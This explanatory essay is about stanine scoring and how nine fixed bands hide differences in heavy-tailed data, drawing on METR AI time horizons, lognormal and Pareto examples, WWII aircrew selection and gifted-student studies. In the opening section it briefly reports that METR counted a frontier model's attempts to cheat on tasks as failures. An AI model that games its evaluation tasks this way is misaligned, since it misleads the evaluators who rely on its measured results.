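# Stanines and heavy-tailed AI capability scores: what nine fixed bands show and hide

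## How stanines are built from the normal distribution

A stanine, short for "standard nine", is a whole-number score from 1 to 9 that shows roughly where somebody stands in a group. The mean is 5, and the standard deviation is 2 when the group's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The US Army Air Forces used stanines from 1942 to sort aircrew candidates, and schools and test publishers still use them. About 4% of the group gets a 9, which is the highest possible score no matter how far ahead of the others somebody is.

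The ceiling starts to matter when some scores lie very far out, as AI systems' scores do on certain measures. One is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. In June, METR (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours.

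Now fix the nine bands on models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of a few minutes. Both later systems lie beyond the whole group, so both get a 9, although one horizon is about eleven times the other. (No published AI evaluation seems to use stanines. This banding, like the others of AI data that follow, is a new calculation from published figures.)

The factor of eleven is rough. METR's 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its earlier estimates. But even if the true values were 5 hours and 106 minutes, the newer system's would be nearly three times the older one's. The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on METR's decision to count attempts to cheat as failures. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far past the 16 hours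 above which it considers its task suite unreliable, but the stanine is 9 under either scoring rule.

### Reference group, percentile rank and z-score

A stanine has meaning only relative to its reference group, the people or systems whose scores set the band boundaries. *Norms and Standardized Scores* quotes the professional standards for testing, under which norms should refer to clearly described populations with which test users would ordinarily want to compare their own examinees. A University of Minnesota glossary distinguishes the national stanine, which compares a pupil with a nationally representative sample, from the local stanine, which compares the pupil with their own district or school. A pupil at a selective school might therefore have a national stanine of 7 and a local stanine of 5 on the same test.

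The percentile rank of a score is the percentage of the reference group that scores below it. *Standardized Tests (Continued)* gives an example with 150 test-takers, of whom 43 scored below 17 and another 21 scored exactly 17. By this definition, a score of 17 has a percentile rank of 29. Many testers also count half of the ties, which raises the rank to 36. Both calculations use only the order of the scores.

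The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For example, the scores 40, 40, 60 and 60 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the mean. In an example from *The Normal Distribution and scales of Measurement*, the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 10, so a score of 95 has a z-score of (95 − 80) / 10 = 1.5.

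### Two ways to cut the bands

Rank stanines are assigned by ordering the reference group from lowest to highest score. The lowest 4% get a 1, the next 7% a 2, the next 12% a 3, and the remaining six bands take 17, 20, 17, 12, 7 and 4%. In the group of 150, the top 4% is six people, and exactly six scored 24 or 25, so they get a 9. The next band should hold ten or eleven people, but everyone with the same raw score must get the same stanine, so it holds only the eight who scored 22 or 23. The actual shares therefore often differ slightly from the prescribed ones, especially on short tests.

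A linear stanine starts from the z-score instead:

stanine = 2z + 5, rounded to the nearest whole number, with anything below 1 raised to 1 and anything above 9 lowered to 9.

A z-score of 1.5 gives 2 × 1.5 + 5 = 8. A z-score of 4 gives 13, which the cut-off reduces to 9. The boundaries between bands lie where 2z + 5 is halfway between two whole numbers. For example, it reaches 8.5 at z = 1.75 and rounds up to 9. Weisstein's *Stanine* lists all eight boundaries, and the table below shows them beside the shares. The fourth column gives the unrounded shares for an exactly normal population.

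| Stanine | z-score | Fixed share (rank stanine) | Exact normal share | Cumulative share at upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −1.75 | 4% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 2 | −1.75 to −1.25 | 7% | 6.6% | 11% |
| 3 | −1.25 to −0.75 | 12% | 12.1% | 23% |
| 4 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 17% | 17.5% | 40% |
| 5 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 20% | 19.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 17% | 17.5% | 77% |
| 7 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 12% | 12.1% | 89% |
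| 8 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 7% | 6.6% | 96% |
| 9 | above 1.75 | 4% | 4.0% | 100% |

Both methods date from the scale's beginnings. DuBois (1947) reports in *The Classification Program* that two of the Army's testing units based their conversion tables on the 4th, 11th, 23rd and higher percentiles. A third unit at first used standard scores with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, cut off at 1 and 9, which kept the distribution's original shape. It later switched to the percentile method to match the other two.

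Bands 2 to 8 are each half a standard deviation wide, while bands 1 and 9 have no outer edge. In a normal population, leaving the end bands open loses little information because few scores lie far from the mean. About 70% of the people in the top band score within half a standard deviation of its floor, so they are no more spread out than the people in an inner band. Only about 3% of the top band, or roughly one person in 740 of the whole population, score more than three standard deviations above the mean. Grouping the extreme scores into the end bands does reduce the spread slightly, so the fixed shares give stanines a standard deviation of 1.96 rather than exactly 2.

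Two related scales, stens and normal curve equivalents, have higher ceilings than stanines. Stens ("standard tens") have ten bands and a mean of 5.5, which falls on the boundary between bands 5 and 6. The top band starts at two standard deviations above the mean and holds 2.3% of a normal population. Normal curve equivalents run from 1 to 99 with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21. A tester converts a percentile rank into the z-score it would have in a normal population, multiplies by 21.06 and adds 50. The results match percentile ranks at 1, 50 and 99, and testers can average them, though they should not average percentile ranks. Normal curve equivalents are much finer than stanines, but they are also calculated from rank, so the top scorer gets the same score whether its lead is large or small.

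### Where the two constructions part

The two constructions agree in a normal population because each distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, corresponds to a fixed percentage of people below that point. For example, 96% of people score below the point 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a tester can cut at either the distance or the percentage and get the same result, apart from the small rounding in the table. In other distributions, the same distance may correspond to a different percentage or to no fixed percentage.

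Rank and linear stanines differ even in the fairly well-behaved group of 150, which has a mean of 17.94 and a standard deviation of 2.74. A person who scores 23 has a percentile rank of 95, which gives a rank stanine of 8, but a z-score of 1.85, which gives a linear stanine of 9. Nine people get a 9 by the linear method, and six do by rank.

Extreme scores can change linear stanines far more. Suppose the two people who scored 25 had scored 250. Everyone's rank would stay the same, and so would every rank stanine. But the mean would rise to 20.9 and the standard deviation to 26.8, so on the linear method 134 people would get a 5, fourteen would get a 4 and the two leaders would get a 9. Without the cap at 9, the leaders would get a 22. The linear stanines would therefore show that something was unusual, but they would lose nearly all the differences among everyone else, and the cap would still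 hide how far ahead the leaders were. This happens only when the extreme scores belong to the reference group. In the opening case, GPT-5.6 Sol was outside the reference group, so its score did not move the bands set by GPT-4's generation.

Statisticians describe departures of this kind as skew or heavy tails. A distribution is skewed if its scores trail off further on one side than on the other, as incomes do. It has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more frequent than in a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, about one case in 32,000 lies more than four standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 3.5 million lies more than five above. A distribution can have heavy tails on both sides without being skewed, or be mildly skewed without a heavy tail. A heavy upper tail is the departure that matters for the top band.

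### What the unit of measurement has to do with it

Whether a tail is heavy can depend on the unit. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) matches each kind of scale to the statistics it can support. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers carries information. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Percentiles need only order, but means and standard deviations need equal intervals and are in error to the extent that the intervals are unequal.

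Rank stanines depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its square root or logarithm doesn't change them as long as the order stays the same. Linear stanines rely on the assumption that the raw scores form an interval scale, which is often doubtful. Stevens himself seems to have been unsure about scores of this kind. A 1959 version of his table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists "standard scores" among the interval scales with a question mark after them.

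The choice of unit can matter a lot for time horizons. The horizon grew by about 56 minutes from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 618 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.6 Sol. The second step is eleven times the first in minutes but smaller in doublings, about 3.5 against 4.1. Stevens allowed that periods of time can support ratios, so one task can be eleven times as long as another, but the system that can do the longer task does not necessarily have eleven times the ability. A tail that looks very heavy in minutes may look ordinary in doublings. A rank stanine is the same in both units because it discards the distances between scores, which is an advantage when nobody knows the right unit but loses all information about how far apart the systems are.

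Stanines are ordinal at the ends of the scale, whatever kind of score they are computed from. The step from 5 to 6 has a definite size in a normal population, but the step from 8 to 9 does not, because a 9 can stand for any score above the lower boundary of its band.

### Many systems on one measure, one system over many tasks

The distributions discussed so far cover many people or systems, each with one score on the same measure. For example, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol each have one time horizon, and a stanine shows where each stands relative to the others. If this distribution of time horizons has a heavy tail, a few systems are far ahead of the rest.

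Each of those scores also summarizes a distribution of success rates across tasks. METR gives a system well over a hundred tasks, usually with six runs at each, and reduces the results to a time horizon, which is a point on a fitted curve. Quite different patterns of success can produce the same point. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, although a reader might expect it to succeed about half the time on any task near its horizon.

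Those success rates cluster at the two ends, which is nearly the opposite of a bell curve. They also describe tasks rather than AI systems, so dividing them into nine bands would rank the tasks by how well GPT-5 does them and would not give GPT-5 a stanine. A heavy tail here would mean that one system does far better on a few tasks than on the rest, whether or not it is ahead of any other system.

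## Two heavy-tailed populations put through the nine bands

Time horizons may have a heavy upper tail, but METR has measured too few systems for anyone to know the tail's exact shape. Two textbook distributions, the lognormal and the Pareto, are easier to start with because their formulas give the share of cases above any score on a single measure.

### The lognormal and the Pareto distribution

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal one. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation s, the density at a positive score x is

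f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2s²) / (x s √(2π)).

This shape tends to arise when many independent factors multiply, much as a normal distribution arises when they add. Changing μ multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the stanines unchanged, so the calculations below set μ = 0, which makes the median score 1. How heavy the tail is depends on s. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman suggests that the numbers of sightings of 591 bird species in a 2003 North American survey are probably lognormal. The average species had 3,384 sightings and the most common had 138,705.

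In a Pareto distribution, the share of cases above a score x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^a, for any x at or above the minimum score m.

With a = 1.5, doubling the score divides the number of cases above it by about 2.8, however high the starting point. A smaller a gives a heavier tail. City populations are the usual example. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, fitted a = 1.37 to US towns and cities with more than about 52,000 people in the 2000 census. They quote the exponent of the density, which is larger by one, so their own figure is 2.37. The Pareto calculations below mostly use m = 1 and a = 1.5. Pareto found roughly this value of a for personal incomes, according to *Analysis of Stochstic Evolution*.

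It is often hard to tell whether a real data set follows a Pareto or a lognormal distribution. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets suspected of following a power law, the family to which the Pareto belongs. They could rule out the lognormal for only one, and the city and bird data fitted either shape acceptably. They also rejected the power law for the wealth of the richest Americans, which Newman had earlier listed among his power-law examples. The two curves can look almost identical over the range of the data and still give very different predictions far above it, so both go through the bands here.

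### Linear stanines crowd everyone into the middle

Take a lognormal population with s = 1. Its mean is e^(1/2) = 1.65. Its variance is (e − 1) × e = 4.67, so the standard deviation is 2.16. The top band starts 1.75 standard deviations above the mean:

1.65 + 1.75 × 2.16 = 5.43.

The logarithms of the scores are normally distributed, so we can use the normal distribution to find the share above this boundary. The logarithm of 5.43 is 1.69, and about 4.5% of a normal population lies more than 1.69 standard deviations above the mean. The same steps give the shares in the other bands. The table also includes a lognormal with s = 2 and a Pareto with a = 3. We use a = 3 because a Pareto with a = 1.5 has no finite standard deviation.

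| Linear stanine | Normal | Lognormal, s = 1 | Lognormal, s = 2 | Pareto, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.1% | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 54.1% | 0 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 24.2% | 93.6% | 27.5% |
| 6 | 17.5% | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 12.1% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 6.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

With s = 1, about 4% of the population gets a 9, almost the same share as in a normal population, so a tester who checked only that band would notice nothing wrong. But more than half the population gets a 4, and nobody can get a 1 or a 2, because the boundary between bands 2 and 3 lies at −1.05 and lognormal scores are always positive. Band 4 runs from 0.03 to 1.11, so two of its members can differ by a factor of 40.

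Part of the reason is where the top band starts. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) takes a normal distribution and fattens its tails by letting the standard deviation vary around its usual value. Cases become more common within 0.66 standard deviations of the mean and beyond 2.13, and less common in the "shoulders" between. The top band starts at 1.75, in the upper shoulder, so it loses cases near its floor and gains them further out. That result is for a symmetric curve, but the lognormal with s = 1 behaves similarly. It has 1.2% of cases between 1.75 and 2.13 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3% in a normal population, and 3.3% beyond 2.13, compared with 1.7%.

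The two changes don't always cancel this closely. The top band of a lognormal holds 5.8% of the population at s = 0.5 but only 1.0% at s = 2, where nearly 94% get a 5. A top band of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that a population is normal, and empty bands at the bottom are a much better sign that it isn't.

Taking logarithms before banding would give the lognormal exactly the normal shares. It would help less with a Pareto, where the two lowest bands would still be empty and the highest would hold 6.4% of cases.

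### What the top 4% contains

Rank stanines avoid the collapse because each band holds a fixed share of the population, so a heavy tail shows up only in the scores inside the top band. One way to measure this is by the top 4%'s share of the population's total score.

In a lognormal population, the top 4% hold a share Φ(s − 1.75) of the total, where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms and Φ(z) is the share of a normal population below z. The top 4% start 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. Weighting each case by its size moves the bell curve of logarithms up by s standard deviations without changing its width, so the same cutoff is now 1.75 − s standard deviations above the centre. The top 4% therefore hold 23% of the total at s = 1 and 60% at s = 2. *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) derives the full curve, which gives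 the share of the total held by any given fraction of the population.

In a Pareto distribution with a above 1, the richest fraction P of the population holds P^(1 − 1/a) of the total. Newman derives this for wealth, and *Relations Among Different Inequality Measures in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for the share held by everyone else. With a = 1.5, the top 4% hold 0.04^(1/3), or 34%. Newman's estimate for American wealth corresponds to an a of about 1.1, which would give the top 4% about 75%. The 75% figure is shaky because it applies to the whole country a curve fitted only to fortunes above $600 million, and the later test rejected the curve even for those fortunes.

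Totals make sense for incomes or bird sightings, but less so for test scores or time horizons, where nobody has a use for the sum. We can avoid totals by dividing a very high score by the lowest score that earns a 9. The table does this for the 99.9th percentile and for the score that one case in a million exceeds. The normal column uses the earlier example test, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10.

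| | Normal test | Lognormal, s = 1 | Lognormal, s = 2 | Pareto, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total held by the top 4% | 5.1% | 23% | 60% | 34% |
| 99.9th percentile ÷ 96th | 1.14 | 3.8 | 14.6 | 11.7 |
| One-in-a-million score ÷ 96th percentile | 1.3 | 20 | 406 | 1,170 |

In the Pareto population, the 96th percentile score is 0.04^(−1/1.5) = 8.55 and the 99.9th is 0.001^(−1/1.5) = 100, which is 11.7 times as high. Scores at these two percentiles get a rank stanine of 9 in every population, but on the normal test they are about 98 and 111, which a teacher might reasonably treat alike.

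In the last two columns, the lognormal with s = 2 has the larger ratio at the 99.9th percentile, but the Pareto's is nearly three times as large at the one-in-a-million level. The part of a Pareto population above any threshold is also a Pareto population, with the same exponent and a higher minimum. Dividing the top 4% into nine more rank bands would therefore leave the same problem in the new top band. That band would start at 73, with the same spread of ratios above it.

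### When the standard deviation never settles

In a Pareto population with a of 2 or less, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is infinite. High scores are not rare enough to offset the size of their squares, so the contributions from higher and higher scores add up without limit. The mean is still finite if a is above 1, and for a = 1.5 it is 3. Infinite variance is common. Newman fitted exponents to twelve real quantities, and eight of those exponents imply it.

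Any real group is finite and so has a finite standard deviation, even when the distribution it is drawn from has an infinite one. But the group's value varies so much from sample to sample that it is a poor guide to the next one. Newman makes the same point about infinite means. The standard deviation also tends to grow with the size of the sample. The largest of N scores is roughly proportional to N^(1/a), so its square adds about N^(2/a) / N to the variance, and the standard deviation grows in proportion to N^(1/a − 1/2). For a = 1.5 this is N^(1/6), so the standard deviation rises tenfold when the group becomes a million times larger.

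The table shows how this affects linear stanines. The scores are the values at evenly spaced percentiles of the Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, so they contain no sampling noise.

| Size of group | Standard deviation | Floor of top band | Share in top band | Linear stanine for a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 3.0% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 1.8% | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.1 | 43.5 | 0.35% | 6 |

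A score of 10 beats about 97% of the population in every row, yet in a group of a billion its stanine would be 5. As the group grows, the stanine of any fixed score moves towards 5, because the mean levels off while the standard deviation keeps rising. Real random samples would be much more erratic than this table.

The same thing happens with real firms. In *Measuring productivity dispersion*, Yang, Heinrich and colleagues (2019) studied labour productivity, the value a firm adds per employee, using about 4 million observations from France, Italy, Germany and Spain. They drew 20,000 subsamples of each size, and the average standard deviation rose with subsample size. The rise was close to the formula above with a = 1.3, which implies a standard deviation about 6.4 times as large for a sample a thousand times as large. Among subsamples of the same size, the 95th percentile of the standard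 deviation was about ten times the 5th. A firm's linear stanine would therefore depend heavily on how many other firms the tester had sampled, and on which ones.

The 19,447 US towns and cities in the data of Clauset and colleagues have a mean population of about 9,000 and a standard deviation of about 77,800. New York, with 8 million people, contributes 54% of the variance. Removing it lowers the start of the top linear band from about 145,000 people to about 101,000, so every city between those sizes moves into band 9. Removing New York would hardly change the rank stanines, but their top band would hold about 778 places, ranging from towns of about 52,000 people to New York, which is about 150 times as large.

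### Continuing the bands past 9

Removing the cap, so that the half-deviation bands continue to 10, 11 and beyond, would reveal a heavy tail that the top band hides. In a normal population, the 99.9th percentile lies 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so its stanine would be 2 × 3.09 + 5 = 11.2, which rounds to 11. In the lognormal population with s = 1, the 99.9th percentile is a score of 22.0. Its z-score is (22.0 − 1.65) / 2.16 = 9.4, so its stanine would be 24.

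The longer scale has drawbacks, starting with the link between stanine and rank. In a normal population, about one case in 340 would get an 11 or higher. In the lognormal one, it would be one in 47, so nobody could interpret an 11 without knowing the shape of the distribution. The longer scale also wouldn't help with the lower bands, where more than half the lognormal population would still have a 4.

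A higher number would not reliably mean a heavier tail, either. The lognormal with s = 2 has a far heavier tail than the one with s = 1, but its 99.9th percentile gets a 23, compared with a 24 for s = 1, because the standard deviation grows along with the scores. In the evenly spaced Pareto groups, a score of 100 would get a 34 among a thousand cases and a 13 among a million.

If the leader belongs to a reference group of N members, its z-score cannot exceed √(N − 1), because its own score raises the standard deviation. In a group of only ten, the limit is 3, which gives a stanine of 11. If nine AI systems tie and the tenth is ahead, the tenth gets an 11 whether its lead is one point or a million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* has a more extreme example, a million observations that are all −1 except one, which is 1,000,000. The standard deviation is 1,000, so the largest observation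 would get a stanine of 2,005 and the rest would get a 5. The largest would still get 2,005 if it were a thousand times larger.

A tester could instead extend the rank bands, giving a 10 to cases above the 98.8th percentile and an 11 to those above the 99.7th. This keeps the bands tied to rank and works with any distribution, but a case at the 99.9th percentile would get an 11 in every population. A group would also need about 340 members for even one of them to fall in band 11.

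One argument for keeping the cap is that it limits the damage from a mistyped score, which a longer scale would report as an exceptional result. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* generally opposes measures that ignore extreme values, since a measure may stay steady precisely because it is uninformative, but it still recommends checking whether an outlier is real or a clerical error. A tester can do that check without capping the score afterwards.

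The longer linear scale works best when the extreme cases are outside the reference group, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in the opening example, because a larger lead then always gives a larger number. But a stanine extended this way is only a rounded z-score with a different mean and standard deviation, and it loses the fixed one-digit range that made the scale convenient.

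## Aircrew candidates, gifted students and star performers

The stanine's one-digit range suited the US Army Air Forces, which first used it. In 1941 they were expanding so fast that they could no longer find enough recruits with the two years of college they had required for flying training. That July they commissioned John Flanagan, a psychologist from a national testing service, to set up a research programme on choosing pilots. The programme began using tests to assign recruits early in 1942, and its psychologists coined the word "stanine" for the scores. More than 600,000 men took the tests during the war.

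### Choosing aircrew

Nearly all the recruits wanted to be pilots, but the Army also needed about one navigator and one bombardier for every five pilots. Thorndike (1947) writes in *Problems and Techniques* that the programme aimed to assign men to specialties in the way that would make later training and combat most effective. The psychologists therefore gave each man three stanines, one for each job, based on the same tests weighted differently for each job.

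At first the weights were educated guesses, because nobody yet had results from training. DuBois explains the weights of February 1942. Simple arithmetic counted most for navigators and not at all for pilots or bombardiers. Finding aerial photographs on larger photographs counted most for bombardiers, who often had to recognise a target they had seen only in a picture. Finger dexterity also counted for bombardiers, who needed it to set the bombsight. The coordination tests counted only for pilots. Later results supported the heavy weight on mathematics for navigators, but tests of general intellectual level never proved much use for choosing pilots or bombardiers.

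In April 1942 the psychologists gave every test at least a little weight in the pilot score, so they could tell cadets that all the tests counted. They worried that men set on becoming pilots would otherwise fail the navigator's and bombardier's tests on purpose.

Separate scores are useful when different jobs need different abilities. Suppose two jobs need unrelated abilities and equal numbers of men. Random assignment gives each job an average stanine of 5. Sending each man to the job he is better at raises the average to 6.13. This is because the higher of two independent normal scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and a standard deviation is two stanine points. With three such jobs the average is 6.69. The real gain was smaller because the three aptitudes were correlated, but some men had very uneven scores. One cadet whom the Army tested in 1943 had a navigator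 stanine of 8 and a pilot stanine of 3, and he graduated from navigator school.

The psychologists wanted a score that was simple to read and to use in assigning men. There is also a story, possibly a legend, that they chose a single digit because it was compact to record. Thorndike, who worked in the programme, gave another reason for coarse bands in *Applied Psychometrics* (1982), writing that having only nine values makes people less inclined to interpret small differences in score.

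Small differences in scores are often just measurement error. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that scores on two equivalent versions would correlate at 0.9. The typical error in one score is then √(1 − 0.9), or 0.32 standard deviations, which is about 0.6 of a stanine point. A man of exactly average ability would score between the 38th and 62nd percentiles only about two-thirds of the time. Percentile ranks of 45 and 55 both give a stanine of 5, which hides a difference that could easily be error. But banding does not remove the error. Two men with almost equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and their stanines then make the difference look larger than it is.

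### How well the stanines predicted failure

The stanines predicted training results well. *Stanines*, an Army Air Forces booklet on the programme's results, reports that about 77% of men with a pilot stanine of 1 failed primary flying school, the first stage of pilot training, compared with 4% of those with a 9. These figures cover classes totalling more than 185,000 trainees and count as failures the men who left because of poor flying, fear or their own request.

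The failure rate fell steadily between these extremes. In class 44-E, which trained when failure rates were unusually low, DuBois gives these figures for the bands from 2 to 7:

| Pilot stanine | Failed in primary school, class 44-E |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44.1% |
| 3 | 31.3% |
| 4 | 21.0% |
| 5 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 9.1% |
| 7 | 4.9% |

Only 1.4% of the men with a 9 failed. A stanine gave a man's standing among candidates, but his chance of failing also depended on the standard the schools set. Less than a year earlier, in class 43-I, 40% of the men with a 5 had failed. DuBois explains that the schools failed fewer men once they realised how good the new trainees were, and raised their standards again when trained pilots became plentiful.

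Most men with very low stanines never started training, so the ordinary classes gave little evidence about them. In 1943 the psychologists persuaded the Army to admit a group to pilot training regardless of their scores. Some officers objected that the tests were already working, or that such research should wait for peacetime. The recruits admitted this way still had to pass a physical examination, but 42% of them would normally have failed the first screening test. They trained alongside other cadets, and their orders to flying school did not identify them as a special group.

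Of the 1,143 men who entered preflight school, 265 (23%) graduated as pilots. At that rate the Army would have had to start about 430 men for every 100 pilots it wanted. None of the men with a stanine of 1 graduated, and very few of those with a 2 or 3 did. About a quarter of those with a 4 or 5 graduated. Few of the men with an 8 or 9 failed in the flying schools, and many of those who did left for physical or administrative reasons, which the tests were not designed to predict.

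One of the psychologists followed up 31 men whose results contradicted their scores: 15 who scored 8 or 9 but failed, and 16 who scored 2 or 3 but graduated. He attributed the mismatches largely to motivation and the quality of instruction. If he was right, a finer aptitude scale would not have predicted these men's results much better.

### What the Army lost above the cutoff

The Army Air Forces at first had no minimum stanine. It required a navigator stanine of 5 from July 1942, then added minimums for the other jobs and raised them as it gained candidates. By June 1945, it required at least a 7 for all three jobs. A man who qualified for several jobs usually got the one he preferred, so scoring a 9 instead of an 8 often didn't change his assignment.

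A selector needs the most detail near the cutoff, where a small error changes the decision. If the psychologists had known in advance which men with a pilot stanine of 9 would fail, they would have prevented about 4 failures per 100 such men. For men with a 5 in class 43-I, the same knowledge would have prevented 40 per 100. Dividing the top band would therefore have gained little, however much its members differed.

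The Army even discarded some information at the top deliberately. Early in the programme, it added two points to the pilot stanine of a man with a solo flying certificate, or three if he also had at least 30 hours of flying. DuBois notes that it recorded any total above 9 as a 9. A man with a test score of 7 and the three-point bonus therefore got the same stanine as a man with a test score of 9 and the same experience. Both were very likely to pass primary flying school, so losing the difference between them hardly mattered there. The psychologists later dropped the bonus because their improved tests already measured most of what it added.

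The argument depends on how many men the Army needed. In a group with the standard shares, a cutoff of 7 admits 23% of candidates. If the Army had wanted only one candidate in a hundred, the best candidates would all have scored 9, and the Army could not have used the stanine to choose among them.

It also depends on treating success as pass or fail. An adequate pilot and a brilliant one both count as graduates, so graduation rates can't show whether the best men in the top band were much better than the rest. Among 1,150 fighter pilots in advanced training, the Army Air Forces found that those with high stanines tended to hit more targets. In combat, test scores were only weakly related to performance. But combat performance was hard to measure well, since the number of enemy planes a pilot shot down depended partly on how many he met. The Army's results therefore can't settle whether a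 finer scale would have picked out its best combat pilots.

When the Army wanted more detail about pilots in 1944, it replaced the single pilot stanine with separate ones for fighter and bomber pilots. The separate scores helped it decide which type of plane a good candidate should fly. Adding more bands at the top of a single scale would not have helped with that decision.

### Students who had reached the ceiling

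A school has more reason to distinguish between students in the top band, because it can teach two students with a 9 quite differently. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to find and help students with exceptional mathematical ability. Many of them got nearly every question right on tests for their own age, so those tests couldn't show how much their abilities differed.

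Stanley solved this with above-level testing, giving students a test meant for older ones. He invited students of about 12 or 13 who had scored in the top few percent on ordinary tests to take the SAT, an American college admission test. Its mathematics section runs from 200 to 800, and the students' scores spread over most of that range. In the study, a score of about 390 by age 13 counted as the top 1%, 500 as the top 0.5%, and 700 as the top one in 10,000.

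An easy test can't distinguish among top students. A harder test can, but converting its scores to stanines discards the differences within the top band. The SAT removed only the first of these ceilings. Compared with their own age group, students with scores of 390, 500 and 700 would all get a 9, because all three are in the top 1% and a 9 covers the top 4%. If ability is normally distributed, a scale without the cap at 9 would give a 10 to a student at the floor of the top 1% and a 12 to one at the one-in-10,000 level.

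Changing the reference group also removes the second ceiling. Suppose, for convenience, that the older students who normally take the SAT have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Scores of 390, 500 and 700 then have linear stanines of 3, 5 and 9. The same nine bands now separate the young students, although a few still reach the top band.

The study then followed the students for decades to see whether these differences mattered. In *Academic Achievement in Mathematics and Science of Students Between Ages 13 and 23*, Benbow (1992) analysed 1,996 students from the top 1% over ten years. She compared the students in the top quarter of SAT mathematics scores with those in the bottom quarter. The top quarter did significantly better on 34 of 37 measures covering high school, college and graduate school.

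The differences lasted into working life. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1% for about twenty years. Students in the top quarter of this group at age 13 were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate, hold a patent, have a high income, or have tenure at one of the 50 highest-ranked US universities.

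In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether higher scorers had more patents simply because they got more education. They followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and compared only people whose highest degree was at the same level. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the SAT score they had got by age 13.

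These studies don't show that ability alone caused the differences. The students had volunteered for testing, and a very high score could bring encouragement or a place on an advanced course. Many people in the bottom quarter also did very well. But whatever the cause, the early scores helped predict later achievement, and a stanine would have discarded all of that information.

The top band can hide useful differences even when scores are normally distributed, without a heavy tail. In a normal population, the top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the top quarter of that group starts at 2.81. The gap is about half a standard deviation, the width of one ordinary stanine band. Whether losing this detail matters depends on how the score will be used.

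### Is job performance heavy-tailed?

The SAT measures ability, but employers care more about what people produce. If a few workers produce many times as much as their colleagues, a top band that groups the best 4% together could hide most of what an employer wants to know. Psychologists disagree about how often output is this unequal.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued in *The Best and the Rest* that individual performance usually follows a power law rather than a normal distribution. They assembled 198 samples with 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. More than three-quarters were researchers, from 54 academic fields, and the study measured their performance by counting their papers in their field's leading journals over about ten years. For the other groups, it used measures such as award nominations for entertainers and election wins for politicians. A Pareto distribution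 fitted better than a normal one in 186 of the 198 samples.

That is strong evidence against a normal distribution for these counts, but weaker evidence for a Pareto, since a lognormal might have fitted as well or better.

In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) raised the more basic objection that much of the tail came from the choice of measures and samples. In their view, a suitable measure should reflect what workers actually do, combine many pieces of behaviour, and cover the full range of workers and performance. It should also compare similar jobs over a fixed period, without incentives that distort the results. They found that measures meeting these conditions often produced distributions close to normal.

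The sample matters in the journal data because it included only researchers who had published at least one paper in a leading journal. If all researchers were equally good and published an average of one such paper in the period, with differences due only to chance, about 37% would publish none and be missing from the data. Of those who remained, 58% would have one paper, 29% two, 10% three and 3% four or more. This distribution is strongly skewed even though the researchers are equally good.

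But chance and missing researchers can't explain everything. In the same imaginary population, fewer than one in five million of the remaining researchers would have ten or more papers. If a real field contains many people with ten papers, its researchers must differ in something, such as ability, resources, experience or number of co-authors.

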